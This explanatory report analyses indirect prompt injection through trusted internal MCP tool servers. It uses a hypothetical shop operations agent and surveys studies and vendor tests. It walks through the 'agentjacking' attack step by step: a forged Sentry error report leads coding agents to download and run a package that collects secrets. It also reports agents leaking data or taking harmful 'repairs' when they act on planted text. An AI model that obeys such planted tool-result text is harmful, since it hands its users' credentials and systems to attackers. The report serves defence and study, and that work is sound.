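# Prompt injection through trusted internal tool servers, and who is responsible for it

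## Tool servers, tool results and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool might search a database, open a web page or restart a machine. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the text the model reads (its context), passes on its tool calls and enforces its permissions. The tools run in separate programs called tool servers, and what a server returns after a call is called a tool result.

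Many of these servers are internal, meaning that the agent's own organisation runs them or has approved them as trusted. Typical examples are log stores, ticket systems and company databases. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. Web pages and email are the obvious places to guard against this, but the text an internal server returns may also come from an outsider. Researchers have shown agents acting on such text, and people disagree about who was responsible for preventing it.

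### An operations agent

Suppose a company runs an online shop and gives its on-call engineers an operations agent. When the shop breaks at night, the agent looks up the errors, reads any related tickets and repairs what it can.

| Component | What it holds or does | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Error-log server | Records of failures, which the shop's applications write | Search and read |
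| Ticket server | Fault reports and requests from employees and customers | Search and read |
| DNS tool | Controls the records that map the shop's web address to a machine | Change records |
| Deployment tool | Puts new versions of the company's code into service | Deploy code |

A platform team operates the error-log server and a support team operates the ticket server. A third team built the agent, connected it to both servers, and put them on the harness's list of trusted sources. Their results therefore skip a security vendor's filter that checks web pages and incoming email for planted instructions. So that the engineers could sleep, the third team also let the agent change DNS records and deploy code without asking an engineer each time.

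### One tool call, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents and servers a common format for calls and results. The July 2026 announcement of its current revision reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Agents that read error logs are now common. In the same announcement, Honeycomb, which sells a system for searching logs and other operational data, said that agents now make nearly a fifth of the interactive queries it handles each month.

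The specification's chapter on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out the sequence. Applied to the example, at the moment when an engineer asks why the checkout is failing, it runs as follows:

1. The harness asks each server which tools it offers. The server returns a name for each tool, a description in plain language and a schema of the arguments it takes. The harness makes these available to the model.
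2. The model proposes a call. It writes out the name of the error-search tool and the arguments, say the checkout service and the last hour.
3. The harness checks the proposal against the agent's permissions and sends it to the error-log server. (The part of the harness that does this is the "client" in MCP's vocabulary.) Under the current revision every request carries the client's identity and protocol version, because the protocol no longer keeps a session open between calls.
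4. The server runs the search and returns a result, which is a list of content items, usually text, with a flag that marks errors.
5. The harness adds the result to the context. The model reads it together with the engineer's question, the harness's own instructions and everything that came before, and then either answers or proposes another call.

The last step matters most for what follows. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) located it in the source code of a working harness, where a module appends the tool result to the session, along with any additional context the result brings. The model may then select another tool. The assessment calls these "normal composition mechanisms", which seems right, since an agent would be of little use if its next step could not depend on the last result. MCP also relies on text from servers to steer the model's next action in ordinary,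 harmless use. A server that tracks a shopping basket returns an identifier in its result, and the model copies the identifier into its next call. When a call fails, clients should pass the server's error message to the model so that it can correct itself.

However, a tool result need not identify its author. Model Context Protocol lets a server annotate its content with an intended audience, a priority and a time of last modification, but none of these records who wrote it. A server may also declare a schema for its output, which clients should check results against, but this checks only the form of the output, so a string field passes whatever text it contains. The specification also recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, and it requires servers to sanitise their outputs but gives no method for doing so.

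### Indirect injection and the confused deputy

Once a tool result is in the context, no firm boundary separates it from the engineer's question. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a search box. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine never runs the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, instructions and data alike. Developers can mark the data, train the model to give it less weight or scan it for attacks, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. David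 C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever eliminate prompt injection entirely.

Indirect prompt injection is the form relevant to tool servers. The attacker has no access to the AI system but writes something that the system later processes and treats as an instruction. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a request for approval in a CV that a recruiter's model will score.

Tool results may be a worse carrier than a CV. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, writes an agent's input as

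x = (s, u, r, t, π),

where s is the system's policy, u the user's instruction, r retrieved content such as web pages, email and tickets, t tool output such as the result of a database lookup, and π the application's rules on what it may execute. The tests keep u harmless and put the hostile text in r or t. The reason for separating the two is that tool output often describes what the agent should do next. If the agent treats it as an authority, an attacker who influences the output gets from planted text to a planted action in one move. In an MCP system the line between r and t is hard to hold, though, because a ticket and a database row both arrive as tool results.

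The damage depends on the agent's permissions, and computer security has long called this pattern the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it stored usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the necessary permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

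A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and no way to keep them apart. He also asked who was to blame, and answered that the code was correct when it was written but became wrong when he and his colleagues later gave the compiler permission to write in that directory.

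The operations agent is in much the same position, since it may deploy code and a customer who files a ticket may not. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) pointed out early on that when MCP tools that act for the user are combined with text from untrusted people, those people can in effect operate the tools. He added that the problem is not a flaw in MCP itself, because it arises wherever a model with tools reads such text. David C argues that a designer can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", and that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For the shop, that means a stranger with access to the DNS records and the deployment system.

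### Who sent a result, and who wrote it

The harness can and should verify that these servers belong to the company, but the available checks are too narrow to establish that the tool results are free of injected instructions.

TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, shows that the harness reached the machine named in the address. OAuth, a standard for delegating access, shows that the user is allowed to use the server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that neither shows whether the organisation permits that server to provide tools; a hostile address can have a valid certificate. A publisher can also sign a server's release, the exact package of code that runs, but the signature covers any hidden routine in that package too. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), the signature establishes where the code came from but does not guarantee anything about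 what the code does with data.

Tool names are weaker evidence than any of these. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) represents what a client sees of a tool t as

attr(t) = {n(t), d(t), σ(t), m(t)},

that is, its name, description, input schema and other metadata. These need not include a verified provider. A hostile server connected to the same client can therefore advertise a tool that the model picks in place of the legitimate one, without anybody breaking into the legitimate server. Adding a fifth element, p(t), for the verified identity of the provider would close that gap if the client enforced it.

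With all of these protections, the company can be confident that a result came from the ticket server. But authentication identifies only the sender, and the text may have been written by anyone whose words the server stores, such as a customer who filed a ticket last night. To identify the author, the harness would need the text's provenance, a record of who wrote it or could have altered it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, treats indirect injection as a problem of tracing whether malicious content affected a later tool call, an argument, a stored memory or an outside action.

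Even defences built to trace influence can rely on the sender's identity. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* notes that CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that attach security labels to data, label a tool's reply mainly from the identity of the tool and the inputs to the call. If the label is based on the tool, a reply that mixes an employee's words with a customer's gets one label for both.

### Relaying, misconfigured and compromised servers

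What an attacker can do through an internal server depends on the condition the server is in.

A **relaying** server works correctly, and its job includes returning text that outsiders wrote. An attacker can only add text. Willison's example is a server that connects an agent to a WhatsApp account, which lets anyone who can message the user put text in front of the model. The ticket server is a relaying server once the support team opens it to customers. The information it records itself, including the time of each ticket and the account that filed it, remains reliable.

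This condition is common. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 177 tools on 20 widely deployed MCP servers, assuming an honest user, an honest server and outside data that an attacker may control. Human evaluators confirmed 95 of the tools as vulnerable, and 132 passed external data into the model's context without sanitising it. "Vulnerable" here means that an attacker's text can reach the model through the tool in a usable form, whether or not any given model would obey it. Zhang and colleagues chose this test, rather than measuring how often attacks succeed, because success varies so much with the attack's wording and the model.

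A **misconfigured** server has settings or code that let an unauthorised person write to it or steer its results. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines one such fault, in which a server grants authorisation for the whole server instead of for each caller. A later caller can then act on permission that the server stored for an earlier one. The fault is easy to miss because the server does have an authorisation check, and a reviewer may confirm only that one exists. What an attacker can do depends on the fault. On a ticket server, a fault of this kind might let an outsider edit tickets under an employee's name, which would make the author field unreliable, whereas on a relaying server that field could still be trusted.

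An attacker who has **compromised** a server controls its code, credentials or host, and can falsify anything the server sends, such as the text, date or author of a record, or a report that a search found no errors. Earlier approval does not protect against this. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a server that an attacker takes over weeks after a security team has audited and approved it. Clients keep using the server because MCP has no built-in way to check that a tool still matches what the team approved. In another example, the attacker replaces code that the server loads from an outside delivery network. The catalogue recommends that clients store hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the tool definitions they have approved. A stored hash would reveal a changed tool description, but not a false search result from a tool whose description is unchanged.

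The model cannot tell from a single result which of these conditions holds, because in each of them it receives text from the ticket server. A defence that relies on the ticket's author field can work with a server that relays text, but it may fail with a misconfigured one. If the server is compromised, the attacker chooses what the field contains.

### "Trusted" as a policy designation

The harness in the example lists both servers as trusted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, including whether the attack is spread over several texts, whether the user can see it and whether it aims to change the agent's memory. The one that applies here is the source label, which records whether the instruction arrived through a source that the system's policy designates as trusted or untrusted. In the paper's example,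 an agent reads an email while summarising an inbox. If the policy trusts internal mail, an instruction from an attacker inside the organisation counts as trusted, even though the identical instruction from an outside sender would count as untrusted.

The "trusted" label thus describes the policy, and Chang and colleagues state that it neither guarantees that content is benign nor authorises every instruction in it. The user's task and the governing policy still limit any authority the source has, they add. An attacker who poisons a trusted resource can evade restrictions that apply only to untrusted inputs. Benchmarks have rarely examined this problem. AgentDojo, which is widely used, does not specify whether the content carrying its attacks is trusted. DualView, a recent benchmark, is the first that Chang and colleagues found to focus explicitly on the question.

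The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also leaves others to decide which servers are trusted. It requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, the server's own description of how the tool behaves, as untrusted "unless they come from trusted servers", but its chapter on tools has no test for identifying those servers. At the shop, the team that connected the agent decided to trust both servers because colleagues operate them. That is a reason to trust the operators, but not the customers who file tickets or whatever the shop's applications copy into their error records.

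## How an outsider's text gets into an internal tool server

A customer can put text into the shop's ticket server by filing a ticket. Other routes require a security failure, such as a server that accepts calls from strangers, a server that builds database queries unsafely, or a software package that someone has replaced.

Researchers have published many flaws in tool servers since 2024, but most don't let an attacker inject prompts. Suppose a stranger can call the shop's ticket search without logging in. The stranger can read the company's tickets, but this doesn't change what the operations agent's next search returns. If the stranger can also call a tool that edits tickets, the stranger's words may enter the agent's context through its next search.

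An attacker who exploits a flaw to run commands on a server's machine can probably also change the server's code or data, and so falsify its results, but published reports of such flaws rarely demonstrate that step.

### Fields that outsiders may fill

When the shop's checkout fails, the application writes a record to the error log. The record often includes parts of the failed request, such as the address the visitor asked for, the contents of a form, or the headers (short lines of text sent with every web request, for instance to identify the browser). Whoever sends the request can write anything in these fields. The agent that later investigates the failure finds the visitor's text inside a record that the company's own software wrote. Published attacks through Sentry error reports and Cloudflare records used this route.

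The error-log server is therefore a relaying server. The attacker can add records but cannot decide when an agent will read them. *MCP-38* describes a case from early 2025 in which the outsider's text was a file in a public GitHub repository. A developer's assistant read the file through a GitHub server, then used a second tool to send out data from private repositories.

Some of these fields are easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues built MCPSEC, a program that uses a language model to predict where outside text could enter a tool's results, working only from the tool's name, description and input schema. They compared it with a simpler language-model reviewer given the same information. Of the 95 tools their evaluators confirmed as vulnerable, MCPSEC found 94 and the simpler reviewer found 81. Most of the tools the simpler reviewer missed belonged to collaboration services such as GitHub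 and Slack. It had assessed each operation as a whole, and treated merging a pull request (a proposed change to some code) or looking up a user's profile as routine use of a trusted platform. MCPSEC examined each field of the reply separately and flagged the pull request's title and the profile's biography, which other GitHub users can write. A team approving a server for internal use could easily make the simpler reviewer's mistake.

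Even a tool that changes data can return an outsider's text. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an attacker writes instructions into the description of a Slack user group. When someone else in the workspace later asks an agent to rename the group, the tool may return the old description along with the new name. The source code supports this, but the researchers could not run the test, which needs a paid workspace and permission to manage groups.

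Their September 2026 study also gives the best available measurement of this route. They drew 20 servers at random from 86 verified ones on a popularity ranking and took up to ten tools from each, 177 in all. The sample includes servers for Sentry, GitLab, Atlassian and Supabase, which are the kind of systems a company might well connect to an internal agent. MCPSEC flagged 143 of the tools, and at least two evaluators examined each of those:

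- **Source code.** 132 tools applied no sanitisation between external data and the model, five applied partial filtering and six sanitised effectively.
- **Behaviour when run.** 16 tools returned external content word for word, and 88 rearranged it in ways that could still preserve an instruction. Another 20 returned only metadata, and in 19 no external content reached the output.

The paper describes the 132 tools as 92.3% of those examined, but 92.3% is their share of the 143 that MCPSEC had flagged. Nobody assessed the other 34 for sanitisation, so the share of the whole sample could be as low as 75%, which is still high. Where a planted instruction would not have survived, it was usually because the tool normally returned only an identifier, a count or a status code, and rarely because of a deliberate defence.

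Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers treat a valid reply from a service as safe input for a model, when they should ask where the service got the text. That diagnosis seems right, but it is less clear that all 132 tools are faulty, since a ticket server that deleted every sentence resembling an instruction would be of little use to a support team.

### Missing authentication and exposed servers

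At first, most MCP servers ran as programs on the user's own computer, where the operating system controls who can reach them. When a server communicates over HTTP, its developer has to add a check on who is calling. The server is misconfigured if it lacks this check or if the network lets in callers it should keep out. What an attacker can gain from a misconfigured server depends on the tools the server offers.

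For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned the public internet for such servers in July 2026. Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, package registries and internet-wide scanners, and sent each one the opening message of an MCP session. This confirmed 640 servers over four runs. Padilla then tested 414 of them with 34 purpose-built test modules and filed 68 security advisories, 19 of which are public.

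Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, but some of these used API keys or fixed tokens instead, so not all were open to anyone. In the one run that recorded it, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a caller use their tools with no credential. The 91.8% figure is probably too high for internet-facing servers in general, because Padilla excluded any server that answered the first probe with an authentication error, which removed many of the better-protected ones.

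Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands without requiring a credential. Padilla based the count mainly on tool names, descriptions and schemas, and sent only harmless test commands. If the tools work as described, an attacker could use them to take over the machines running these misconfigured servers. The attacker might then be able to change what another person's agent reads, but this is an inference, because the study excluded attacks on agents through hostile documents.

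The automated modules flagged 47 servers for poisoned tool descriptions and 22 for prompt injection through tool output. Padilla warns that counts from individual modules are estimates, because nobody has yet measured how often the modules are wrong.

Researchers at Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, used an AI-supported tool to review how roughly 300 official MCP servers communicate with the databases and services behind them, and published three vulnerabilities. Akamai calls the three representative of a broader problem but does not say how many of the 300 servers had similar faults.

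Two of the three flaws involve missing authentication. StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, accepted calls over HTTP on every network interface without requiring a login. It also accepted any query that began with the SQL keyword SELECT, regardless of what followed. This flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Akamai writes that the flaw can allow a full takeover of the database, although the queries it describes are of a type that reads data. The other server, for Alibaba's managed database service RDS, let callers use a tool that searches descriptions of a company's tables without logging in. Alibaba declined to fix the flaw.

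Both flaws leak data, but Akamai does not show that either lets an attacker change what an agent later reads. The severity score is a poor guide to the risk of prompt injection because it measures potential damage to the system and its data. An unauthenticated tool for editing tickets might score lower than the Pinot flaw but be much more useful for planting instructions.

An outsider can also reach a server that has no public address, for example through DNS rebinding. An employee opens the attacker's web page, and the attacker then changes the DNS record for the page's domain to point to a machine inside the company. The browser still treats that machine as part of the attacker's site, so code on the page can send requests to a tool server on that machine and read the replies.

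Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, had two published flaws of this sort in 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026), Google had added settings to restrict which sites could connect, but left in an older line of code that allowed all of them. This affected only an older method of connecting. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* records that the settings allow every host and site by default, although the server prints a warning when it starts. Neither advisory describes an attack on an agent. An attack is probably possible where the toolbox has a tool that writes to a database, because the attacker's page could then store text for an agent to read.

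### Faults between the server and its back end

A tool server usually has a database or another service behind it, called its back end. The server turns the caller's arguments into a query, command or web request and sends that to the back end. A server that does this carelessly is misconfigured, and a caller can make its back end do things that the tool was not supposed to allow.

The third vulnerability Akamai found is an SQL injection in the server for Apache Doris, another analytics database. This server had more protection than most. It verified each user, assigned a clearance level and checked queries before running them, but it did not check the argument that names the database. An attacker could put extra SQL statements in that argument, and the server would place them at the front of the final query. The query check also covered only the first part of the text. According to Akamai,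 anyone with access to a connected client could execute arbitrary commands on the database.

This flaw could plausibly lead to prompt injection. If the server's database account has write access, the attacker could change stored rows, and an agent that later queried them would receive the attacker's text from a server that appears to be working normally. With a read-only account, the attacker could do much less. Akamai describes only the commands, so the link to prompt injection is an inference from what SQL allows.

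Server-side request forgery is a flaw in which a server takes an address, or part of one, from the caller and sends a request there without checking where it leads. Since the server is inside the company's network, the caller can use it to reach internal machines.

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that five organisations had fixed flaws of this type in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five. He wrote that a JPMorgan server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One checked each address against a list of allowed domains, and the other fetched any address it received.

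Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and that teams that shared no code or owner would therefore all produce it. He takes the five fixes as confirmation. They are good evidence that capable teams make this mistake, but we cannot tell from a list of successes how common it is. In June he had put part of the blame on the protocol. His paper *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) states that the MCP specification defines no normative security requirements. This is too strong, since the specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs.

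Much of the news report relies on Mohiuddin's own account, but public vulnerability records confirm the Google flaw, which was in the same MCP Toolbox for Databases. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* traces it to an HTTP client that did not safely limit redirects, so a request to a permitted address could end up at another. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that a crafted path could come directly from an attacker or from a "malicious data-driven prompt".

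The reply to a forged request goes to whoever made the call. If an attacker calls the server directly, the agent never receives the reply. But if the agent makes the call, using an address the attacker planted in a ticket, the server would fetch the attacker's page and return its contents as an internal tool result. A short piece of planted text could then bring in much longer text, which the attacker could change at any time. None of the published accounts of the five flaws that Stanciuc covers demonstrates this, so it too is an inference.

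*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, May 2026) reports 118 vulnerable paths in 87 MCP servers. The researchers analysed 15,452 repositories of MCP server code in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Their program traces data from a caller's arguments to sensitive operations, such as running a command, and from outside sources to the results that the server returns. It produced 549 groups of candidate findings, which the researchers reviewed manually to confirm the 118 paths. Of these, 111 execute code, five execute database queries and two allow request forgery.

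Hou and colleagues confirmed problems in 87 of more than 15,000 servers, while Zhang and colleagues found unsanitised outside text in most of the tools they examined. The two studies counted different things. Hou and colleagues looked for faults they could report to a maintainer, and they note that public advisories about MCP usually concern a specific harmful operation. A ticket server that returns tickets would not normally receive an advisory, so counts of published vulnerabilities probably miss most servers that relay outside text.

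The two directions can also combine. Hou and colleagues tested their program on 32 known vulnerabilities, and in eight of these, text that a server returned could contribute to a later harmful call. One involved a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications in groups of containers called pods:

1. An outsider gets text into a pod's log.
2. An agent asks the server for the log, and the server returns it.
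3. The text influences the arguments that the agent writes for its next call.
4. The server builds a command from those arguments without proper checks and runs it.

The server at first only relays text, but the text an outsider plants then lets them run commands on the server's machine. The outsider could then perhaps falsify every later result the server returns, although the vulnerability record covers only the ability to run commands.

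In another case, a server for looking up published security reports fetched each report from a website and executed part of the reply as code. Anyone who controlled that reply could run code on the server without having to influence the model.

### Replaced packages, changed dependencies and stolen credentials

An attacker can compromise a server through any of the software it runs. Most servers use packages by other developers, which use further packages, and an attacker who replaces one of these gains whatever access the server has. The client may not detect the change because, as *MCP-38* points out, it may identify a server only by its web address or its location on disk, and both stay the same when the code changes.

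An attacker who controls the server's code in this way can falsify a single result and leave the rest alone, which makes the change hard to notice.

There is little evidence on how often attackers replace packages used by MCP servers. Padilla's modules found indicators of supply-chain weakness in 14 of the 414 tested servers, but these do not show that anyone has replaced a package. More is known about what happens once a hostile server is connected. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) gave agents email, document and cryptocurrency tasks, and in some tests added a malicious server to their tools. The agents then leaked protected data or took an unauthorised action in 34.5% of 863 completed runs. The tests used four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and two smaller ones), all well behind the current generation, so the percentage is weak evidence of how today's agents would behave.

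What an attacker can do with stolen credentials depends on which ones were stolen. With the password that the ticket server uses for its database, an attacker can rewrite any ticket without changing the server's code. With one support employee's login, the attacker can probably write only what that employee could, and under that employee's name. The stolen login makes the author field false for some tickets, though it doesn't compromise the server as a whole.

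Some of the faults already described can expose credentials. Padilla's tests flagged 18 servers for revealing tokens or similar secrets, for instance in error messages, and some servers that used fixed tokens had predictable or empty ones. In one confirmed request forgery, a server appeared able to reach the internal address from which a cloud machine obtains its credentials. Padilla inferred this from a delay of 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison request, and did not retrieve any credentials. An attacker who retrieved them could access the systems they unlock, including the records an agent reads if the cloud account's permissions allow it.

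### Six developer pitfalls

Few of these faults require a sophisticated attacker or an unusual developer mistake. Hao and Tan mention misconfigured proxies and overly permissive routing as ordinary ways to expose a server by accident. They also define six recurring pitfalls in how developers build servers and connect them to agents.

| Pitfall | What the developer does | Bearing on what the agent reads |
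|---|---|---|
| Tool description as policy | Puts rules, such as where to send messages, in a tool's description | Whoever can edit the description can instruct the agent |
| Overly permissive schema | Accepts any text as a recipient, address or URL | None directly, but planted text can supply the destination |
| Cross-tool forwarding | Lets output from one tool pass freely into another | Can carry an outsider's text into a second system |
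| Image-to-tool leakage | Checks text but not the words inside images | Instructions can arrive in a screenshot or a scan |
| Missing audit logs | Does not record the arguments of risky calls | None directly, but an attack is harder to reconstruct |
| Unvalidated high-risk inputs | Relies on the agent to restrict itself | None directly, but the server carries out a call that planted text has steered |

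Cross-tool forwarding is a particular concern in a company with several internal servers. If the shop's agent copies a customer's ticket into an incident report, the next agent may find the customer's text in a system that only employees can write to. The server that stores the report is not defective, and its records may name the first agent as the author. According to Hao and Tan, a reviewer cannot establish this pitfall or image-to-tool leakage from a server's description alone. The reviewer needs a record of an actual run to show that the data moved from one tool to the other.

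Customers often attach screenshots to support tickets, so attacks through images are a practical concern for ticket systems. In a small test, Hao and Tan put the attacker's chosen destination only in an image attachment, and the agent sent its message there in all five runs. Across all their tests, image attacks succeeded in 38.7% of runs, the highest rate of the three types they tried. The overall rate was 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs. These figures come from the same older models and from servers that Hao and Tan built to contain the pitfalls, so they don't measure how many real servers have them.

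### Servers inside company networks

Padilla could examine only servers that are reachable from the public internet. The scan missed servers that run on an employee's own machine, which Padilla thinks may be the majority of all MCP servers, and servers that accept connections only from within a company. It also covered only some of the public servers. Padilla confirmed 640, while an internet-wide search by the scanning company Censys in May 2026 found about 21,000 MCP endpoints.

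The servers that a scan finds may also differ from the ones companies rely on. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third run, 193 had disappeared three days later. Many of these were presumably experiments or temporary deployments, whereas a company's ticket server may run for years. The scan doesn't show whether internal servers are safer. An internal server could be safer if it sits behind the company's login system and has a team to maintain it, or less safe if its developers left out authentication because they expected the network to keep strangers away.

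Studies of code apply somewhat better to internal servers. If a company runs an affected version of the Doris server, it has the SQL injection vulnerability too, though an attacker would first need access to a client. The same is true of the paths that Hou and colleagues found. But a repository does not show the settings a company has chosen, the permissions of its database accounts or any changes its engineers have made. None of these studies covers servers that a company wrote for itself. Zhang and colleagues chose well-known open-source servers so they could check their predictions, and acknowledge that private ones may differ.

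The first route is the hardest to measure from outside the company because it depends on the company's own configuration and habits. Whether a customer's words can reach the operations agent depends on who may file tickets, which request headers the applications copy into their logs, and which records other systems forward. Even a server with no known vulnerability may return text written by anyone who visits the shop.

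## What agents do with hostile text from a trusted server

Suppose the shop's operations agent reads an error record that an attacker wrote. The attack succeeds only if the model acts on the text and the agent has permission to do what the text proposes.

Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection for AI agents, ran the best-known tests of how agents respond to hostile text from a trusted server. In June 2026 it reported planting text in Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications, and in August it presented similar attacks through Cloudflare and Datadog. Tenet reported that agents acted on the text most of the time. These figures come from a vendor, and SiliconANGLE (2026) covered its commercial launch in June, the month it released the first of them. Press reports also disagree about what some of the figures measure.

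### Why ranking sources gives no guarantee

A model reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, so any markers that the harness puts around a tool result are tokens too. They affect the model only through what it learned about them in training. Developers therefore train models to rank text by its source. In the "instruction hierarchy", a method OpenAI researchers published in 2024, the system's instructions come first, then the user's, then tool results. Some training examples contain planted instructions in low-ranking text, and the model learns to answer as if those instructions were absent.

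The developers' published guidance is similar. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, give tool outputs no authority by default. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, not commands. But the constitution also allows Claude to trust a well-established programming tool more than an unreliable website, unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty. That is reasonable, since a coding agent that doubted every test result would get little done. However, Sentry is also a well-established programming tool, and it can relay a stranger's text without being faulty.

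Such training gives no guarantee, and neither does a warning in the prompt. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) reports Tenet's finding that agents ran its code even when detailed system prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. The article doesn't give the attack's success rates with and without the warning, so the warning may still have helped.

An attacker can also plant a log record that describes a fault and a plausible repair without giving any orders. The on-call engineer has asked the operations agent to find out what is wrong and repair it, so an agent that carries out the planted repair seems to be doing what the engineer asked. Source ranking doesn't help here, because it only resolves conflicts between instructions, and the record doesn't appear to conflict with the engineer's request. The model would have to judge whether the record is true and whether the repair makes sense.

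Pasquini and colleagues studied this problem in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), before Tenet's demonstrations. They sent requests that caused errors in a running system and placed false explanations of those errors in the system's own records. Agents managing the system then took harmful actions, mistaking them for repairs. The researchers automated the attack, which needed no prior knowledge of the target.

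### Agentjacking through Sentry

Tenet called its June attack "agentjacking". The Hacker News (2026) describes the steps:

1. The attacker finds the target's Data Source Name (DSN), a credential that lets an application send error reports to Sentry. Companies put DSNs in the code of their public web pages, and Sentry documents this as safe because a DSN allows its holder to write reports but not to read them.
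2. The attacker uses the DSN to send Sentry a false error report.
3. The report contains text in Markdown, a simple formatting language. When Sentry's MCP server returns the report, the planted text has the same appearance as Sentry's own template and seems to offer a resolution.
4. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues.
5. The agent retrieves the report and follows the supposed resolution, which is to download and run a software package.
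6. The package runs on the developer's machine with all of the developer's permissions.

Sentry's server is a relaying server here. The attacker never breaks into it, or into anything the target owns.

The attacker controls much of what the agent sees. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* lists the error message, tags, user information and stack trace (the record of which code was running when the failure occurred) among the fields that a DSN holder can fill. A coding agent can often read the source code and look for the reported fault, so Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) probably goes too far in arguing that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether a real crash produced an error. But the attacker can also read the public web page's code, and could forge a stack trace that fits it.

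In the tests, Tenet controlled the package, which came from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. HEAL Security reports that the package looked for secrets in the machine's environment variables, checked the sizes of configuration files for services such as AWS, and inspected the network interfaces. It then sent Tenet a summary in traffic labeled as a security scan. A real attacker could have taken the secrets themselves, including cloud keys and credentials for private code repositories.

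The agents were Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the technique worked on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. A pipeline may have no developer watching the agent, so an agent there is more like the shop's operations agent than one on a laptop is.

The attack evades controls that look for unauthorised actions, because the developer or the agent is allowed to take each step. To software that looks for intruders on a developer's machine, it would look like a familiar program downloading a package from a familiar place. Tenet also makes the broader claim that no security control sees the attack, but Callahan reports that Sentry activated a filter against a particular string during the research, so someone evidently noticed the activity. Tenet itself later advised companies to deny agents outbound network access by default and, according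 to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, said that this alone stops the download.

### What the June figures count

Reports of agentjacking repeat three numbers: an 85% success rate, more than 100 organisations, and 2,388 organisations exposed. The "more than 100" figure has caused the most confusion.

Sources disagree on whether the figure of 100 in Tenet Security's tests counts targets or successes. The Hacker News writes that Tenet tested the attack against over 100 organisations and succeeded 85% of the time, and SiliconANGLE also describes tests across more than 100 enterprise environments. But Tenet itself wrote that it "saw 100+ agents act on injected errors in controlled testing", which is a count of successes. Hackread and TechSpective (2026) also treat the figure as a count of successes, but of organisations rather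 than agents.

Tenet's own wording is more reliable. The arithmetic also supports it, because an 85% success rate at just over 100 organisations would give fewer than 100 successes unless there were at least 118 targets. So the 85% probably comes from a separate set of trials. Callahan reports that the 85% was measured against Claude Code in controlled tests, while the 100 agents were counted over several rounds of validation. However, Callahan's byline suggests that an AI system wrote the article, and two other accounts differ on which agents the 85% covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* applies it to the most popular agents, including Cursor and Codex, and HEAL Security calls it an overall rate across leading coding agents. None of these reports gives the number of trials.

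Without that number, it's hard to know what the 85% means for a company. Planted text can fail because the model declines to act on it, or because nobody asks an agent to look at that error. If Tenet counted only cases in which an agent read the report, the 85% reflects only the first kind of failure. The count of 100 agents is hard to interpret for the same reason. If Tenet had planted errors at all 2,388 exposed organisations, 100 successes would be a rate of about 4%, whereas 100 successes from 120 attempts would be 83%.

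Tenet says the 100 organisations ranged from a Fortune 500 enterprise to independent developers. Hackread identifies one of them only as a Fortune 100 technology company worth about $250 billion.

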